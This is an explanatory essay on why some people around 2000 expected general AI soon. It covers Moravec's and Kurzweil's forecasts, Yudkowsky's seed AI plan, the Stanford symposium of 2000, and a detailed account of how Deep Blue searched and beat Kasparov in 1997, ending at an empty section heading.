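# Deep Blue, Eurisko, genetic programming and Moore's law as evidence around 2000 that general AI was near

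## Who argued that general AI was near, and what they pointed to

Around 2000, a small group of roboticists, inventors and transhumanist writers argued that machines could match human intelligence within years or decades. (Transhumanists hold that people can and should use technology to go beyond the limits of human biology.) They relied mainly on four pieces of evidence. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue had beaten the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Eurisko, a program that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote in the early 1980s, had found new heuristics, or rules of thumb, in areas as different as a war game and chip design. John Koza's genetic programming, a method that breeds computer programs by selection, recombination and mutation over many generations, had produced designs that Koza rated as competitive with human work. Computing power per dollar also kept growing, a trend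 loosely called Moore's law after the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years.

General intelligence here means the ability to learn and solve problems across many unrelated domains, as people do. Kasparov, for example, can play chess, hold a conversation, find his way through a strange city and learn a new card game from a page of rules. A narrow system, such as a pocket calculator, performs well only on the task or class of tasks that its makers built it for. The advocates claimed that the successes of narrow systems, together with the growth in computing power, were evidence about how soon someone would build a general machine. None of them claimed that anyone had done so by 2000.

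### AI's reputation in the 1990s

Artificial intelligence research had a reputation for bad forecasts. Marvin Minsky, the head of MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory, had said in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. Herbert Simon, another founder of the field, had predicted that machines would be able to do any human work by 1985. A writer for American Heritage (2001) contrasted these predictions with Minsky's admission in 1982 that the problem was among the hardest in all of science. In the intervening years, researchers had failed to make a computer understand a simple children's story as well as a four-year-old does. Many had turned to narrower goals, including vision, mobile robots, and expert systems, which apply rules taken from human specialists in one field such as medical diagnosis.

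Expert systems brought a boom in the 1980s, with start-up companies and a great deal of public money, and then a bust. People in the field called the bust an "AI winter", a term that *AI winter*, an archived Wikipedia article, traces to a public debate at the 1984 meeting of the field's American association. In *Between the Booms*, published in Communications of the ACM, the historian Thomas Haigh writes that investors stopped funding AI start-ups, researchers found grants harder to get, and combined attendance at AI conferences fell from a peak in 1986 to a low around 1999. He also quotes Rodney Brooks, who took over the MIT laboratory in 1997: "Nobody talks about replicating the full gamut of human intelligence any more."

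Attendance and grants only measure how fashionable the field was, though, and the usual story of boom and bust is too simple. *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, a companion column by Haigh in Communications of the ACM, disputes the common belief that AI had an earlier winter in the 1970s, a decade when the research community grew steadily. The 1990s were productive too. By the end of the decade home computers could take dictation, and from 1996 banks used neural networks, programs that learn by adjusting many numerical weights, to read the figures on cheques. In 2002 Brooks complained of a "stupid myth" that AI had failed, a remark quoted in a later version of *AI winter*.

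However, all of these products were narrow, and observers did not see them as steps towards a mind. The American Heritage writer gave the Microsoft Office Assistant, a cartoon figure that offered help to people typing in Word, as an example of an often-cited AI success, and reported that everyone he knew wanted it to go away. He wrote that Deep Blue had looked like a milestone until most people decided it had only shown that chess could be reduced to a mass of calculation. So anyone who argued in 2000 that general intelligence was close had to explain why their optimism was better founded than Minsky's and Simon's had been.

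### The advocates and their dates

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, thought the early optimists had been wrong because their computers were far too weak. In *Power and Presence*, a summary of a chapter of his book on robots, Moravec (1998) wrote that "the arrival of intelligent machines is paced by the growth of computing power", and that AI researchers had spent three decades on computers no more powerful than an insect's nervous system. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, published in the *Journal of Transhumanism* in March 1998, he compared the retina with robot vision programs to estimate the computing power of the whole brain, and predicted that cheap machines would have that power in the 2020s. That date was for hardware only. He gave a looser date for humanlike robots, writing that the pace of growth would make them possible before the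 middle of the twenty-first century.

Hans Moravec expected intelligent robots to develop from household appliances. In his talk at Stanford in April 2000, transcribed in *will spiritual robots replace humanity by 2100*, he described plans for a robot vacuum cleaner, on sale before 2010, that would explore and map its owner's house. An industry would form around such gadgets and improve them step by step. Perhaps as early as 2010, it would sell a "universal robot", about as clever as a lizard, that could do any simple chore for which someone had written a program. Its successor ten years later would match a mouse and learn from good and bad results. Later robots would rehearse their actions in an internal simulation of the world, and the last would reason abstractly about what they had simulated. He expected the whole process to take thirty or forty years, which puts its end between 2030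 and 2040.

Ray Kurzweil, who invented a reading machine for the blind, wanted to reverse-engineer the brain by scanning it in enough detail to work out its methods and reproduce them in a computer. Moravec told the Stanford audience that this was his main disagreement with Kurzweil. The Christian Science Monitor's *'Human' machines*, a March 1999 review of Kurzweil's new book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, reported his predictions that between 2020 and 2025 it would become possible to scan an entire human brain, and a $1,000 computer would match the brain's processing power. According to an attendee's notes in Ceptual Institute's *Robo-Souls ... more* (2000), Kurzweil said at Stanford that by 2050, $1,000 would buy at least as much computing power as all human brains combined.

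According to the publisher's text for a later book by Kurzweil, he predicted human-level machine intelligence by 2029 in his 1999 book and its 2005 successor. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* summarises the 2005 version as predicting that computers would pass the Turing test by the end of the 2020s, meaning that people conversing with them could not tell them from humans. Kurzweil based the date on two trends, one in computer hardware and one in the tools that observe and model the brain, so he did not assume that faster computers alone would be enough.

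Eliezer Yudkowsky, a programmer and writer in the transhumanist movement, intended to build general AI himself. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999, revised 2000) set out how to reach the Singularity, by which he meant the technological creation of smarter-than-human intelligence. Other writers use the word for a general acceleration of technology. He planned to get there with a "seed AI", a program at first less capable than a human that redesigns itself to become more intelligent, then uses the added intelligence to redesign itself again. In a mailing-list message of November 1999, *Re: AI*, he said that he had invented the term "seed AI" and described the process in more detail. He wrote that a seed AI understands its own source code and can rewrite both the code and the architecture. The cycle ends when the program reaches the limits of the available hardware, or when it has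 become clever enough to design new infrastructure using nanotechnology, the construction of machines at the scale of molecules.

The dates in the *Plan* are deadlines rather than forecasts. Yudkowsky wrote that the target for completing the project should be 2010, "with 2005 being preferable", and that this was "not the most likely date" but "the probable deadline for beating other, more destructive technologies into play". He was thinking of nanotechnological weapons, which he feared could wipe out humanity, and he wanted a smarter-than-human intelligence to exist before anyone had them. He thought it equally possible that AI and nanotechnology would both develop more slowly, and he warned that his side could not rely on finishing by 2005 or on being able to wait until 2020. He called the document an "interventionist" timeline, meaning that it described how to change the future rather than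 predicting it.

Yudkowsky's date for general AI, 2005 or 2010, was a target rather than a prediction. He chose it because of the danger from a rival technology, which is not evidence about how hard AI is. But he also thought that his existing technical ideas were enough to meet the target, given money and programmers, and that is a strong claim about how hard the problem was.

Yudkowsky soon changed his mind about how to build a seed AI. In his original plan, he held that a mind was too complex for any single project with a realistic budget, so he wanted volunteers to develop the core software in the open and an industry to grow around it by selling tools that made programming cheaper. After the Singularity Institute, the nonprofit the plan had called for, was founded in July 2000, he added a note saying that much of the document was obsolete. A private research team would now develop the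 seed AI in three stages, possibly with far fewer resources than he had thought. He attributed the change to a better understanding of seed AI, and cited a newer paper of his own but no results from a running program.

Yudkowsky disagreed with Moravec about what general AI still needed. He wrote that a seed AI would take a huge amount of original design, not just a few simple principles and a lot of hardware. If the growth in computing power had stopped in 2001, Moravec's forecast would have failed, while Yudkowsky's plan, which assumed rented supercomputers, might have survived. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's view was closer to Moravec's. His *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) also started from estimates of the brain's processing power, and made a case for expecting superhuman AI within the first third of the twenty-first century.

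### The form of the argument

When these writers, or their readers, used a particular machine as evidence, the reasoning usually had three steps:

1. A machine did X.
2. People had thought that X requires intelligence.
3. Therefore general intelligence is closer than it seemed.

The first step, that a program succeeded at a task, can be checked against the record, although the record can be less clear than the headlines. The second step, that people thought the task required intelligence, concerns past opinion, which people can revise after the event. Some people in the American Heritage article accepted that Deep Blue had won but decided that chess was only calculation. Once they stopped believing that winning at chess takes intelligence, the conclusion no longer followed.

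The third step hides most of the disagreement, because "closer" can mean at least three things.

A program's success at one task can be cited as evidence that the technique behind it will, with more work, produce many other abilities. Yudkowsky treated Eurisko this way when he called it the best existing example of a seed AI. Judging such a claim requires looking inside the program to see how much of its success came from the technique and how much from knowledge of the task that a person had put in by hand. A technique that works only where somebody has already done most of the thinking will not generalise far.

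Moravec treated Deep Blue as evidence that machines would keep improving, so its place on a curve mattered much more than its inner workings. He plotted the rating of chess programs from 1956, when they played very poorly, to Deep Blue's victory in 1997. He called chess "a thin slice of AI" and did not suggest that Deep Blue's special chess chips could do anything else. He argued that general-purpose computers would in time become more powerful than those chips, and that machines would then start to match people in more ordinary skills. The argument requires that the curve keep rising and that ordinary skills lie on the same curve as chess.

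A result like Deep Blue's can also be taken to prove only that **a machine can do a particular task**. The 1997 match ended any doubt that a machine could beat the best human chess player. This reading is the most secure but the least informative, because it doesn't indicate when general AI will arrive. Extending it to general intelligence requires assuming that the task is a fair sample of what minds do, which a critic can deny.

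The same evidence can support one reading but not another. If Deep Blue's chips could evaluate only chess positions, it is poor evidence that a method will generalise, but it can still be a good data point on Moravec's curve. Moore's law does not fit the three-step form, because it is a price trend and not a machine that did something. It can support only the argument from trends, and only for someone who already believes that ability follows computing power.

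### The Stanford symposium of 1 April 2000

Advocates and doubters met at Stanford University on 1 April 2000 for a free symposium, "Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?" Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist at Indiana University who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, organised and moderated it. Stanford's departments of computer science and philosophy were among the sponsors. The announcement, which Engelbart forwarded to a mailing list a few days earlier (*Hofstadter's Saturday, April 1st, Special*, 2000), presented the event as a response to the books by Kurzweil and Moravec. It described the books' scenarios as often shocking, but the books themselves as "not the works of crackpots". An attendee estimated the overflow crowd at 700 to 800 (Ceptual Institute, *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?*, 2000).

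The four main speakers were Kurzweil, Moravec, Sun Microsystems' chief scientist Bill Joy, and John Holland, the inventor of genetic algorithms, which search for good solutions by imitating natural selection. Koza sat on the panel with the nanotechnology researcher Ralph Merkle, the *Wired* editor Kevin Kelly and Frank Drake, a radio astronomer who led the search for signals from other civilisations. The Foresight Institute, which promoted nanotechnology, later called the event the best academic debate on machine intelligence in years. Merkle was part of Foresight, so its praise was not fully impartial.

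Hofstadter told the audience that he had stacked the panel. Linksvayer (2000) explained in *Re: Hofstadter Symposium*, a report to a transhumanist mailing list, that this meant inviting nobody who believes that intelligence requires a biological brain. The philosopher John Searle, who held that it is a mistake to think of the brain as a digital computer, would have been an obvious choice for that side. The speakers could therefore assume that machine intelligence was possible and argue about when it would come and whether anyone should want it.

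Much of the afternoon's discussion was about whether general AI was desirable. Joy had just published an article in *Wired*, "Why the future doesn't need us", and he called for researchers to give up work on the most dangerous technologies, including robotics. Merkle and Moravec opposed him. Joy was no ally of Kurzweil and Moravec, but his alarm about robots made sense only if their predictions were roughly right. Kelly doubted the premise that robots would replace people. In his own account, The Technium's *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?*, he argued that new species seldom replace old ones and mostly settle into their own niches, and he expected the same of artificial minds. A calculator already beats everyone at arithmetic but threatens nobody, because it is a different kind of intelligence. If Kelly was right, engineers could keep building superhuman narrow systems for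 a long time without getting any closer to a machine that resembles a person.

Linksvayer saw Kurzweil and Moravec as expecting rapid development, and Holland and Koza as doubting it. Holland thought that researchers understood too little about intelligence to get far without much better theory. Koza stressed the enormous amount of computation that his own experiments had needed to imitate even a tiny part of what a brain does. In Linksvayer's account, neither offered an alternative date. Their doubts still carried some weight because the two men had invented genetic algorithms and genetic programming, which the announcement had listed among the fields that, according to Kurzweil and Moravec, were helping to make human researchers obsolete.

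## How Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997

Whether Deep Blue's victory was evidence about general intelligence depends partly on where its good moves came from. It found most of them by searching through a very large number of possible continuations, guided by chess knowledge that engineers and grandmasters had put in by hand. People had prepared a few of the moves in advance, including the most famous move of the deciding game.

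Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed Deep Blue's chess chips, started building chess computers as a student at Carnegie Mellon University and joined IBM in 1989 with his colleague Murray Campbell. Hsu (1999), in *IBM's Deep Blue chess grandmaster chips*, traces their approach to the late 1970s, when the program Chess 4.5 suggested that speed might work better than earlier attempts to imitate human chess thinking. Belle, a special-purpose machine from Bell Laboratories, reached national master strength in the early 1980s. One of Hsu's original goals was to see what would happen if he made a machine like Belle a thousand times faster.

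### Searching the game tree

Each legal move in a chess position leads to a new position, and each reply leads to another. Programmers call this branching set of positions a game tree, and they call a single move by either player a ply. An average position offers about 35 legal moves, so there are more than a million possible sequences of four plies.

In 1949 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, outlined the design that chess programs still followed in 1997. The program looks ahead a limited number of plies (moves by one side) and uses a formula, the evaluation function, to score the positions it reaches. It then works backwards from those scores using a rule called minimax, which assumes that the computer will always choose its best move and the opponent will always choose the reply worst for the computer.

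Suppose the computer can choose between moves A, B and C, and the opponent has three replies to each. The scores are in pawns, so +2 means the computer is about two pawns ahead.

| Computer's move | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 | Value of the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +2 | +5 | +4 | +2 |
| B | +1 | +6 | +8 | +1 |
| C | +3 | +6 | +7 | +3 |

The computer should play C. Move B could lead to +8, but only if the opponent blunders.

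Minimax needs all nine scores to work this out, but alpha-beta pruning can get the same answer from fewer. Suppose the program examines A first and finds that it is worth +2. The first reply to B gives +1, so the opponent can hold B to +1 or less. A is already better, so the program skips the other two replies to B. It has to check all three replies to C, because none of them brings the score down to +2. This makes seven positions examined. If the program had started with C, it could have dropped A and B after one reply each and examined only five. If it had taken the moves in the order B, A, C, it would have examined all nine.

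How much alpha-beta saves therefore depends on the order in which it examines moves, and with the worst ordering it saves nothing. With perfect ordering, it examines only about twice the square root of the number of positions that minimax examines, so the same computer can look roughly twice as far ahead. Hsu designed his chips to try promising moves early, starting with captures of the opponent's most valuable piece by the least valuable piece that could take it.

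A search that stops at a fixed depth can also badly misjudge a position. If the last ply is a queen capturing a pawn, the program counts a pawn won and misses the recapture that loses the queen. Chess programs avoid this with a quiescence search, which continues through captures until one side runs out of them or prefers to stop. According to Hsu, this usually multiplies the number of positions by only two to four. In an early measurement, it improved play as much as four extra plies of ordinary search, which can multiply the number of positions by a thousand. Deep Blue's quiescence search also followed some checks and escapes from check.

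The team also added selective extensions. When a line of play was forcing, meaning that one side had few sensible replies, the program searched it more deeply than other lines. In the 1997 match, the ordinary search reached about 12 plies, but the extensions took some forcing lines to about 40.

### Chess knowledge put in by hand

The evaluation function worked in two stages. The first, fast stage counted the pieces, scored each one for the square it stood on, and recognised some simple endings. If the result was far above or below the range of scores that could affect the search, the chip skipped the second stage. This happened often, because a search that tries every move spends much of its time on terrible ones. In a 12-ply search, 60 to 90 per cent of the positions were out of balance by more than a pawn.

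At realistic search depths, only about 15 per cent of positions reached the slow stage, which scored subtler features such as pawn structure, trapped pieces and king safety. Put simply, the chip measured each feature, multiplied it by a weight and added up the results. Some features were elaborate. Before the king had castled, for example, the chip assessed its safety on the left, on the right and in the centre, then combined the three scores according to how easy it would be to castle on each side.

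People chose the features and set the weights. Hsu credited the grandmaster Joel Benjamin with advice on improving the evaluation. The team also tested a smaller version, Deep Blue Jr., in games against the grandmasters on the project. Because the software could change each weight separately, Hsu did not need to play chess well and only had to know whether a feature was important. The team also added knowledge that no chess book contains, to stop odd behaviour that human players never show. Hsu attributed this behaviour to computers optimising exactly what their programmers tell them to and having "no common sense".

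Deep Blue had a book of opening moves prepared in advance, backed by an "extended book" that scored moves using 700,000 games by strong players. In the second game of the 1996 match, a configuration error left the machine without its ordinary opening book, but the extended book still enabled it to reproduce established opening theory up to move 13.

Each of Deep Blue's chips stored tables of results for a handful of endgames with very few pieces. The largest table covered a king and pawn against a lone king, so the chip could look up whether the side with the pawn would win instead of searching for the answer.

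### What 200 million positions a second bought

The 1997 machine was an IBM supercomputer with 30 linked processors, each controlling 16 chess chips, for a total of 480. These figures come from Hsu, who designed the chips, so they are more reliable than those in Moravec's 1998 article on brain-scale hardware, which gives 256 chips and 32 processors. IBM's web page *Deep Blue* also gives 32 processors. Moravec's error does not affect his conversion of Deep Blue's speed into MIPS, because he based it on positions per second rather than the number of chips.

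Each chip could search 2 to 2.5 million positions a second, giving the whole machine a theoretical maximum of about a billion. Its sustained speed was 200 million positions a second. Hsu thought more programming could have raised this by a factor of two to four, but the team spent the time on chess knowledge instead. *The implications of Deep Blue vs Kasparov* (Seirawan, Simon and Munakata, 1997) gives a lower speed of 100 million a second, or about 18 billion positions in the three minutes allowed for an average move. Hsu's figure for a move was close to 40 billion.

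In a typical 12-ply search, one general-purpose processor handled the first four plies, all 30 shared the next four, and the chess chips did the last four and the quiescence search. The general-purpose processors covered two-thirds of the depth but examined less than 1 per cent of the positions, so the programmers could give them complicated rules about which lines to extend without slowing the search much.

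The depth a program can search at a given speed depends on its effective branching factor, the number by which each extra ply multiplies the work. Hsu wrote that four extra plies multiplied the number of positions by about a thousand, which makes the factor about 5.6. This is close to the square root of 35, as expected from alpha-beta with good move ordering. A 12-ply search then requires about a billion positions. Deep Blue could search nearly 40 times that many per move, and the quiescence search and the extensions presumably used up most of the difference. Plain minimax would have needed more than 500 years to search 12 plies at the same speed.

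The returns on speed are modest. A machine ten times faster searches only about 1.3 plies deeper. Wikipedia's *Deep Blue (chess computer)* cites an estimate by the computer-chess writers David Levy and Monty Newborn that an extra ply adds 50 to 70 points to a player's Elo rating. Kasparov's was about 2815. Deep Blue was roughly a thousand times faster than the best commercial program on a personal computer of the time. On these figures, its speed let it search about four plies deeper than that program, an advantage of 200 to 280 points.

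Besides speed, Deep Blue had the chess knowledge that its team had worked hard to add. In early 1997 a hardware fault slowed a single test chip to about the speed of a commercial program on a PC. The chip still won all ten games it played against two of the best such programs. Hsu calculated with about 95 per cent confidence that the slowed chip was at least 200 rating points stronger than its opponents. He warned that such a rating had no bearing on real playing strength, because his chips kept exploiting the same positional weaknesses in the commercial programs. Even so, the result suggests that Deep Blue was more than a faster version of an ordinary chess program. IBM's page attributes its skill to "brute force computing power", which leaves out the added knowledge.

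### The lost match of 1996

Kasparov first played Deep Blue in Philadelphia in February 1996 and won by 4 points to 2, with one point for a win and half a point for a draw. Deep Blue won the opening game, the first time a computer had beaten a reigning world champion under normal tournament conditions. Kasparov won the second game and drew the next two.

In the fifth game of their 1996 match, Kasparov offered a draw after 23 moves. Deep Blue's team declined, and the machine lost. In the last game Kasparov avoided sharp tactics and slowly improved his position, while Deep Blue made moves that achieved little. By the end its pieces were stuck in a corner of the board.

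Campbell told Scientific American that the single win was very important to the team because it showed they were on the right track. But Hsu concluded from the rest of the match that Kasparov had found the machine's weaknesses within four games, and that speed alone could not protect it from an opponent who learned. For the rematch, Hsu's team redesigned the chip to hold as much chess knowledge as possible and made the weights easy to change, so they could respond if Kasparov found a new weakness.

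### The rematch of May 1997

Deep Blue won the rematch in New York by 3½ to 2½. Five of the six games sold out, according to *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, a report on a University of Alberta website.

| Game | Date | White | Result | Moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 May | Kasparov | Kasparov won | 45 |
| 2 | 4 May | Deep Blue | Deep Blue won | 45 |
| 3 | 6 May | Kasparov | Draw | 48 |
| 4 | 7 May | Deep Blue | Draw | 56 |
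| 5 | 10 May | Kasparov | Draw | 49 |
| 6 | 11 May | Deep Blue | Deep Blue won | 19 |

Kasparov won the first game comfortably. Near the end Deep Blue made a puzzling rook move, reportedly because of a bug in which the program could not select a good move and fell back on a fail-safe.

**Game two** caused the lasting argument over whether IBM had cheated. On move 36 Deep Blue could have sent its queen forward and won two pawns. It exchanged pawns instead, and on the next move it placed a bishop on a strong central square, which left Kasparov with almost no active play. He expected computers to take material. The bishop move looked too sophisticated for a machine to him and many others, and after the game he accused IBM of having a grandmaster intervene. *Deep Blue's cheating move* (Silver, 2015) examined the charge 18 years later.

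Calculation could have produced the same choice. If Deep Blue had gone after the pawns, Kasparov could have advanced a central pawn and obtained strong counterplay. That reply comes six plies into the line, well within a 12-ply search. Later tests with two commercial programs only partly support this explanation. Deep Shredder ranked Deep Blue's 36th move second, and Fritz ranked it fourth. The move was therefore unusual for a computer but close to other programs' top choices, and Deep Blue had its own evaluation function and searched deeper than PC programs of its day. The suspicion that a person chose the moves rested on how they looked, which is weak evidence.

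Kasparov resigned nine moves later, probably in a position that he could have drawn. Deep Blue had just moved its king to the wrong square, and he could have answered with a queen move leading to perpetual check, in which repeated checks force a draw. Hardly anyone saw this at the time. A chess column in The Independent called his final position hopeless. In *Deep Blue*, a thread on a computer-chess forum, one participant recalled that several people had spent all night running every computer they had to convince others that the game was drawn. Kasparov learned of the missed draw from friends the next morning. The king move was a serious mistake, but a grandmaster could easily have missed the draw too, so the mistake does not settle whether anyone had helped the machine.

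In game three Kasparov opened with an unusual pawn move to take Deep Blue out of its opening book, but the game was drawn. He ran short of time in the fourth and may have lost winning chances through hurried moves. In the fifth he again seemed to be winning, but Deep Blue advanced its king up the board and secured a draw. Silver (2015), in *Komodo 8*, compared the games with the machine's logs and the analysis of a much stronger modern program, and reported a win that Kasparov had missed. In The Independent's view, the fifth-game draw was what really broke Kasparov's spirit.

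**Game six** lasted just over an hour. Kasparov chose the Caro-Kann, a solid defence he did not usually play, and his seventh move, a pawn push, allowed Deep Blue to sacrifice a knight. The Independent called this a known trap and suggested he had forgotten to play another move first. Kasparov later said he had meant to take the machine out of its comfort zone. He knew about the sacrifice, but its benefits were long-term, and he did not expect a computer to give up a knight without a concrete gain.

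Deep Blue played the sacrifice at once, without having to calculate whether it was good. Miguel Illescas, a grandmaster on IBM's team, said in remarks quoted by Cape Argus (2024) that the team had told the machine that morning to take on that square if Kasparov pushed the pawn, without checking its database: "Just play don't think." The most celebrated move of the deciding game was therefore a human decision. But the team made it before the game, as human players do when they prepare openings with assistants, whereas Kasparov had alleged intervention during play.

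The sacrifice had not yet won the game. By the eleventh move Deep Blue was out of its opening book and had to find its own moves. According to the same column, Kasparov's real error was his reply on that move, since a quieter pawn move would have left him with a difficult but playable position. Deep Blue evaluated its position as the equivalent of a pawn ahead despite the material it had given up, and the modern program Stockfish puts the advantage at more than two pawns. Kasparov resigned early, on move 19, but this time he was right about the position, as Black could not have held out for long.

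Hsu estimated that Deep Blue performed at about 2875 Elo over the match, slightly above Kasparov's rating, but added that nobody should take a figure from six games too seriously. Kasparov said in 2016, after reviewing the match for a book, that he had come to respect the Deep Blue team more and to think less of the chess on both sides.

### What Deep Blue could not do

Deep Blue did not learn from Kasparov during the match. The team changed the weights of its evaluation function between games, so any adaptation to his style was their work. Hsu wrote that humans learn and that computers also "learn", but "not very well". IoT World Today's *25 Years Ago Today* (2022) contrasts modern chess engines, which learn, with Deep Blue, which relied mainly on an understanding of chess that people had programmed.

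The chess chips in Deep Blue could do nothing else. They generated moves with a grid of 64 circuits, one for each square of the board. To find a capture, the circuits under one side's pieces sent signals in the directions those pieces could move, and the circuits under the other side's pieces detected which pieces were under attack. A bishop's signal ran along the diagonals until it met a piece. The rules of chess were wired into the grid, so it could not be reprogrammed to recognise a face or translate a sentence. The supercomputer around the chips was a general-purpose machine, but without them it had only a tiny fraction of Deep Blue's speed at chess.

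Hsu thought that the skills of Deep Blue's engineers could be used to conquer shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, but that Go might remain well beyond computers in the near future. The engineers would have had to design a new machine for shogi.

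## Whether winning at chess was a step towards general intelligence

In 1989, after beating a predecessor of Deep Blue, Kasparov said that a computer able to beat the world champion would also be able to read the best books, write the best plays and "know everything about history and literature and people", which he thought impossible. Hoekenga (2007), in *Mind over Machine*, a thesis based on interviews ten years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, points out that Deep Blue could do none of this.

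After Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, anyone who had shared his 1989 view had to revise it. Moravec and some commentators concluded that the wider abilities would come, while many philosophers and AI researchers concluded that chess had never required them.

### Kasparov as a witness

Moravec relied heavily on Kasparov's impressions of his opponents. Kasparov claimed to see into their minds during play. He had found only mechanical predictability in every other chess computer, but he reported an "alien intelligence" in Deep Blue, and Moravec asked who could be a better judge. Moravec also cited EQP, a theorem-proving program at Argonne National Laboratory that ran for five weeks in 1996 and proved an algebra conjecture that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years. Mathematicians who examined the proof had a similar impression of creativity. Moravec wrote that in both cases the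 evidence for a mind lay in the machine's performance, not its makeup.

Deep Blue's builders saw no intelligence in it. Moravec replied that they knew exactly how much faster it was than other chess machines, but did not understand chess well enough to appreciate, as Kasparov could, how much better it played. He likewise expected the engineers who best understood how robots worked to be the last to admit that robots had minds, because even a human brain doesn't look intelligent under a microscope.

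Moravec's comparison with the brain is fair, since anything that thinks must consist of parts that don't, but he used it to discount the people who knew most about where the moves came from. Kasparov was excellent at judging whether a move was good but much worse at judging what had produced it. During the match, he saw signs of a mind in the machine's play and suspected that a person was helping. According to Nautilus' *Why the Chess Computer Deep Blue Played Like a Human*, he wrote afterwards that the machine had shown "a very human sense of danger", although nothing in its code resembled human thought. He believed that chess had a uniquely human component, so when a computer beat him, he concluded that it had become more human.

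Kasparov's impression is therefore weak evidence about the machine, and he later abandoned it. In 2010 he wrote in the New York Review of Books that Deep Blue was intelligent only in the way a programmable alarm clock is, and that people were wrong to treat chess skill as a symbol of general intelligence.

### The flooded landscape

Moravec pictured human competence as a landscape, with chess and theorem proving only in the foothills. The peaks are skills such as locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction, which evolution made people good at because they mattered for survival. Arithmetic and rote memorisation lie in the lowlands. Computer performance is water that slowly floods this landscape. It began to cover the lowlands in the middle of the twentieth century, when machines replaced human calculators and record clerks, and by 1997 it had reached the foothills. At that rate,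 he expected it to cover the peaks within another half century, by about 2048.

The picture explains why machines did well at tasks that people find hard and badly at tasks that a toddler finds easy, a pattern that later writers named Moravec's paradox. It also implies that machines will master skills in order of height, and will master all of them if the water keeps rising. This forecast holds only if the difficulty of each skill depends mainly on the computing power it takes.

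Deep Blue's win does not show that chess was a step towards general intelligence. Moravec estimated that the machine had the power of about 3 million MIPS (million instructions per second) when it played chess, but only about a thousand for general purposes. IBM had reached the computing power needed for this one task before general-purpose computers had. Moravec expected them to catch up, but we cannot tell from a chess match whether they would then have the human skills that are hardest for machines.

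At the Stanford symposium in 2000, Holland suggested that the problems facing a lizard are much more complicated than games like chess or Go, according to an attendee's notes published by Ceptual Institute. Moravec could have agreed, since a lizard depends on movement and coordination, which he had ranked among the hardest abilities for computers to match. He did not expect a robot as clever as a lizard until about 2010, well after Deep Blue's match. The two men disagreed about whether faster computers would be enough to reach that level.

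Events since then have not closely followed the order in Moravec's picture. He expected machines to interact as intelligently as any human, on any subject, only once the highest peaks were under water. Language models could hold a fluent conversation on most subjects before anyone sold a robot that could tidy an ordinary kitchen. Fluent conversation is less than Moravec had in mind, but it still came surprisingly early.

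### The second game as a warning

Charles Krauthammer was more alarmed than Moravec. His column *Be Afraid* (Washington Examiner, 1997) attributed Kasparov's loss in the deciding sixth game to a lapse of memory and concentrated on the second game. Kasparov had steered that game into a closed position, where the pieces are more or less locked in and there are few tactics to calculate. Computers had tended to move aimlessly in such positions, but Deep Blue slowly squeezed him, and grandmasters said they would have taken its moves for those of a great human player.

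Krauthammer concluded that Deep Blue had passed the Turing test, though only for chess. He was struck that, according to Joe Hoane, one of its programmers, the team had put no effort into emulating human thought. Krauthammer argued that if enough calculation could accidentally produce something like strategy, machines might acquire other human abilities in the same way, just as larger and more complex brains had given rise to human thought.

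A Turing test restricted to chess leaves out most of what the full test measures. Turing's questioner may ask about anything, so a machine needs very wide knowledge to pass as human, whereas a chess opponent can only ask for another move. The comparison between Deep Blue's growing speed and the evolution of larger brains has a similar weakness. The growing brains of human ancestors controlled whole animals that had to find food and live with one another, but extra speed only let Deep Blue search more chess positions.

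Krauthammer also emphasized Murray Campbell's admission that nobody could say for sure why Deep Blue had chosen a particular move. It did not always choose the same move in the same position, because its processors might exchange results in a slightly different order. This made it hard to predict, but a program can be too complicated to trace and still be unable to do anything new. Despite his alarming title, Krauthammer thought that a more general intelligence might take decades of further advances in computing, and self-awareness perhaps a few centuries.

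### Deep Blue's builders and the racing fruit flies

Hoane also said of Deep Blue: "It is not an artificial intelligence project in any way." He meant that it did not imitate human thought, and IBM said the same publicly. Richard Korf, a computer scientist at UCLA, argued in a paper written just before the match that this definition of AI was too narrow. He counted a technique as AI if it let a machine carry out an intelligent task, whether or not people think that way. Researchers held a workshop on the question, and its collected papers, AAAI's *Deep Blue Versus Kasparov* (1997), include one titled "Does Deep Blue use AI?"

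IBM also had a commercial reason for modesty. The philosopher van Gelder (1997) pointed out in *Into the Deep Blue Yonder* that the company would hardly benefit if the public saw it as Dr Frankenstein. The builders' denial is good evidence about how the machine worked, which few people disputed, but weaker evidence about whether such a machine is intelligent, since that depends on the definition of intelligence.

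John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", thought that chess programmers had largely stopped doing science. In *AI as Sport*, a book review for *Science*, McCarthy (1997) recalled a Russian mathematician's remark that chess is the Drosophila of AI, after the fruit fly that geneticists breed to study heredity. He wrote that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent their time since 1910 breeding fruit flies to race, in which case they would have learned something but mainly produced very fast flies.

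McCarthy described several things that human players do and tournament programs did not. People consider only the more promising moves. They also notice when a move resembles one that failed in a similar position, and drop it unless something has changed. An early Soviet program had done this, but the programs of 1997 spent most of their time rejecting the same moves millions of times. People also divide a position into parts, such as the king's side and the queen's side, analyse each separately and then consider how they interact. To illustrate this advantage, McCarthy imagined chess on a board 8 squares by 32. People would play almost as well as on a normal board, but programs based on existing principles would be unable to search deeply.

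McCarthy thought that programs would need all of these abilities for problems harder than chess. If he was right, Deep Blue showed how far a machine could get without them, which counts against treating it as an advance in method. He estimated that it used many millions of times as much computing as a human player, and he took this as a measure of how little researchers understood about intelligence. He wanted tournaments to limit computation severely so that programmers would have to find better ideas.

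### Whether search is a kind of thinking

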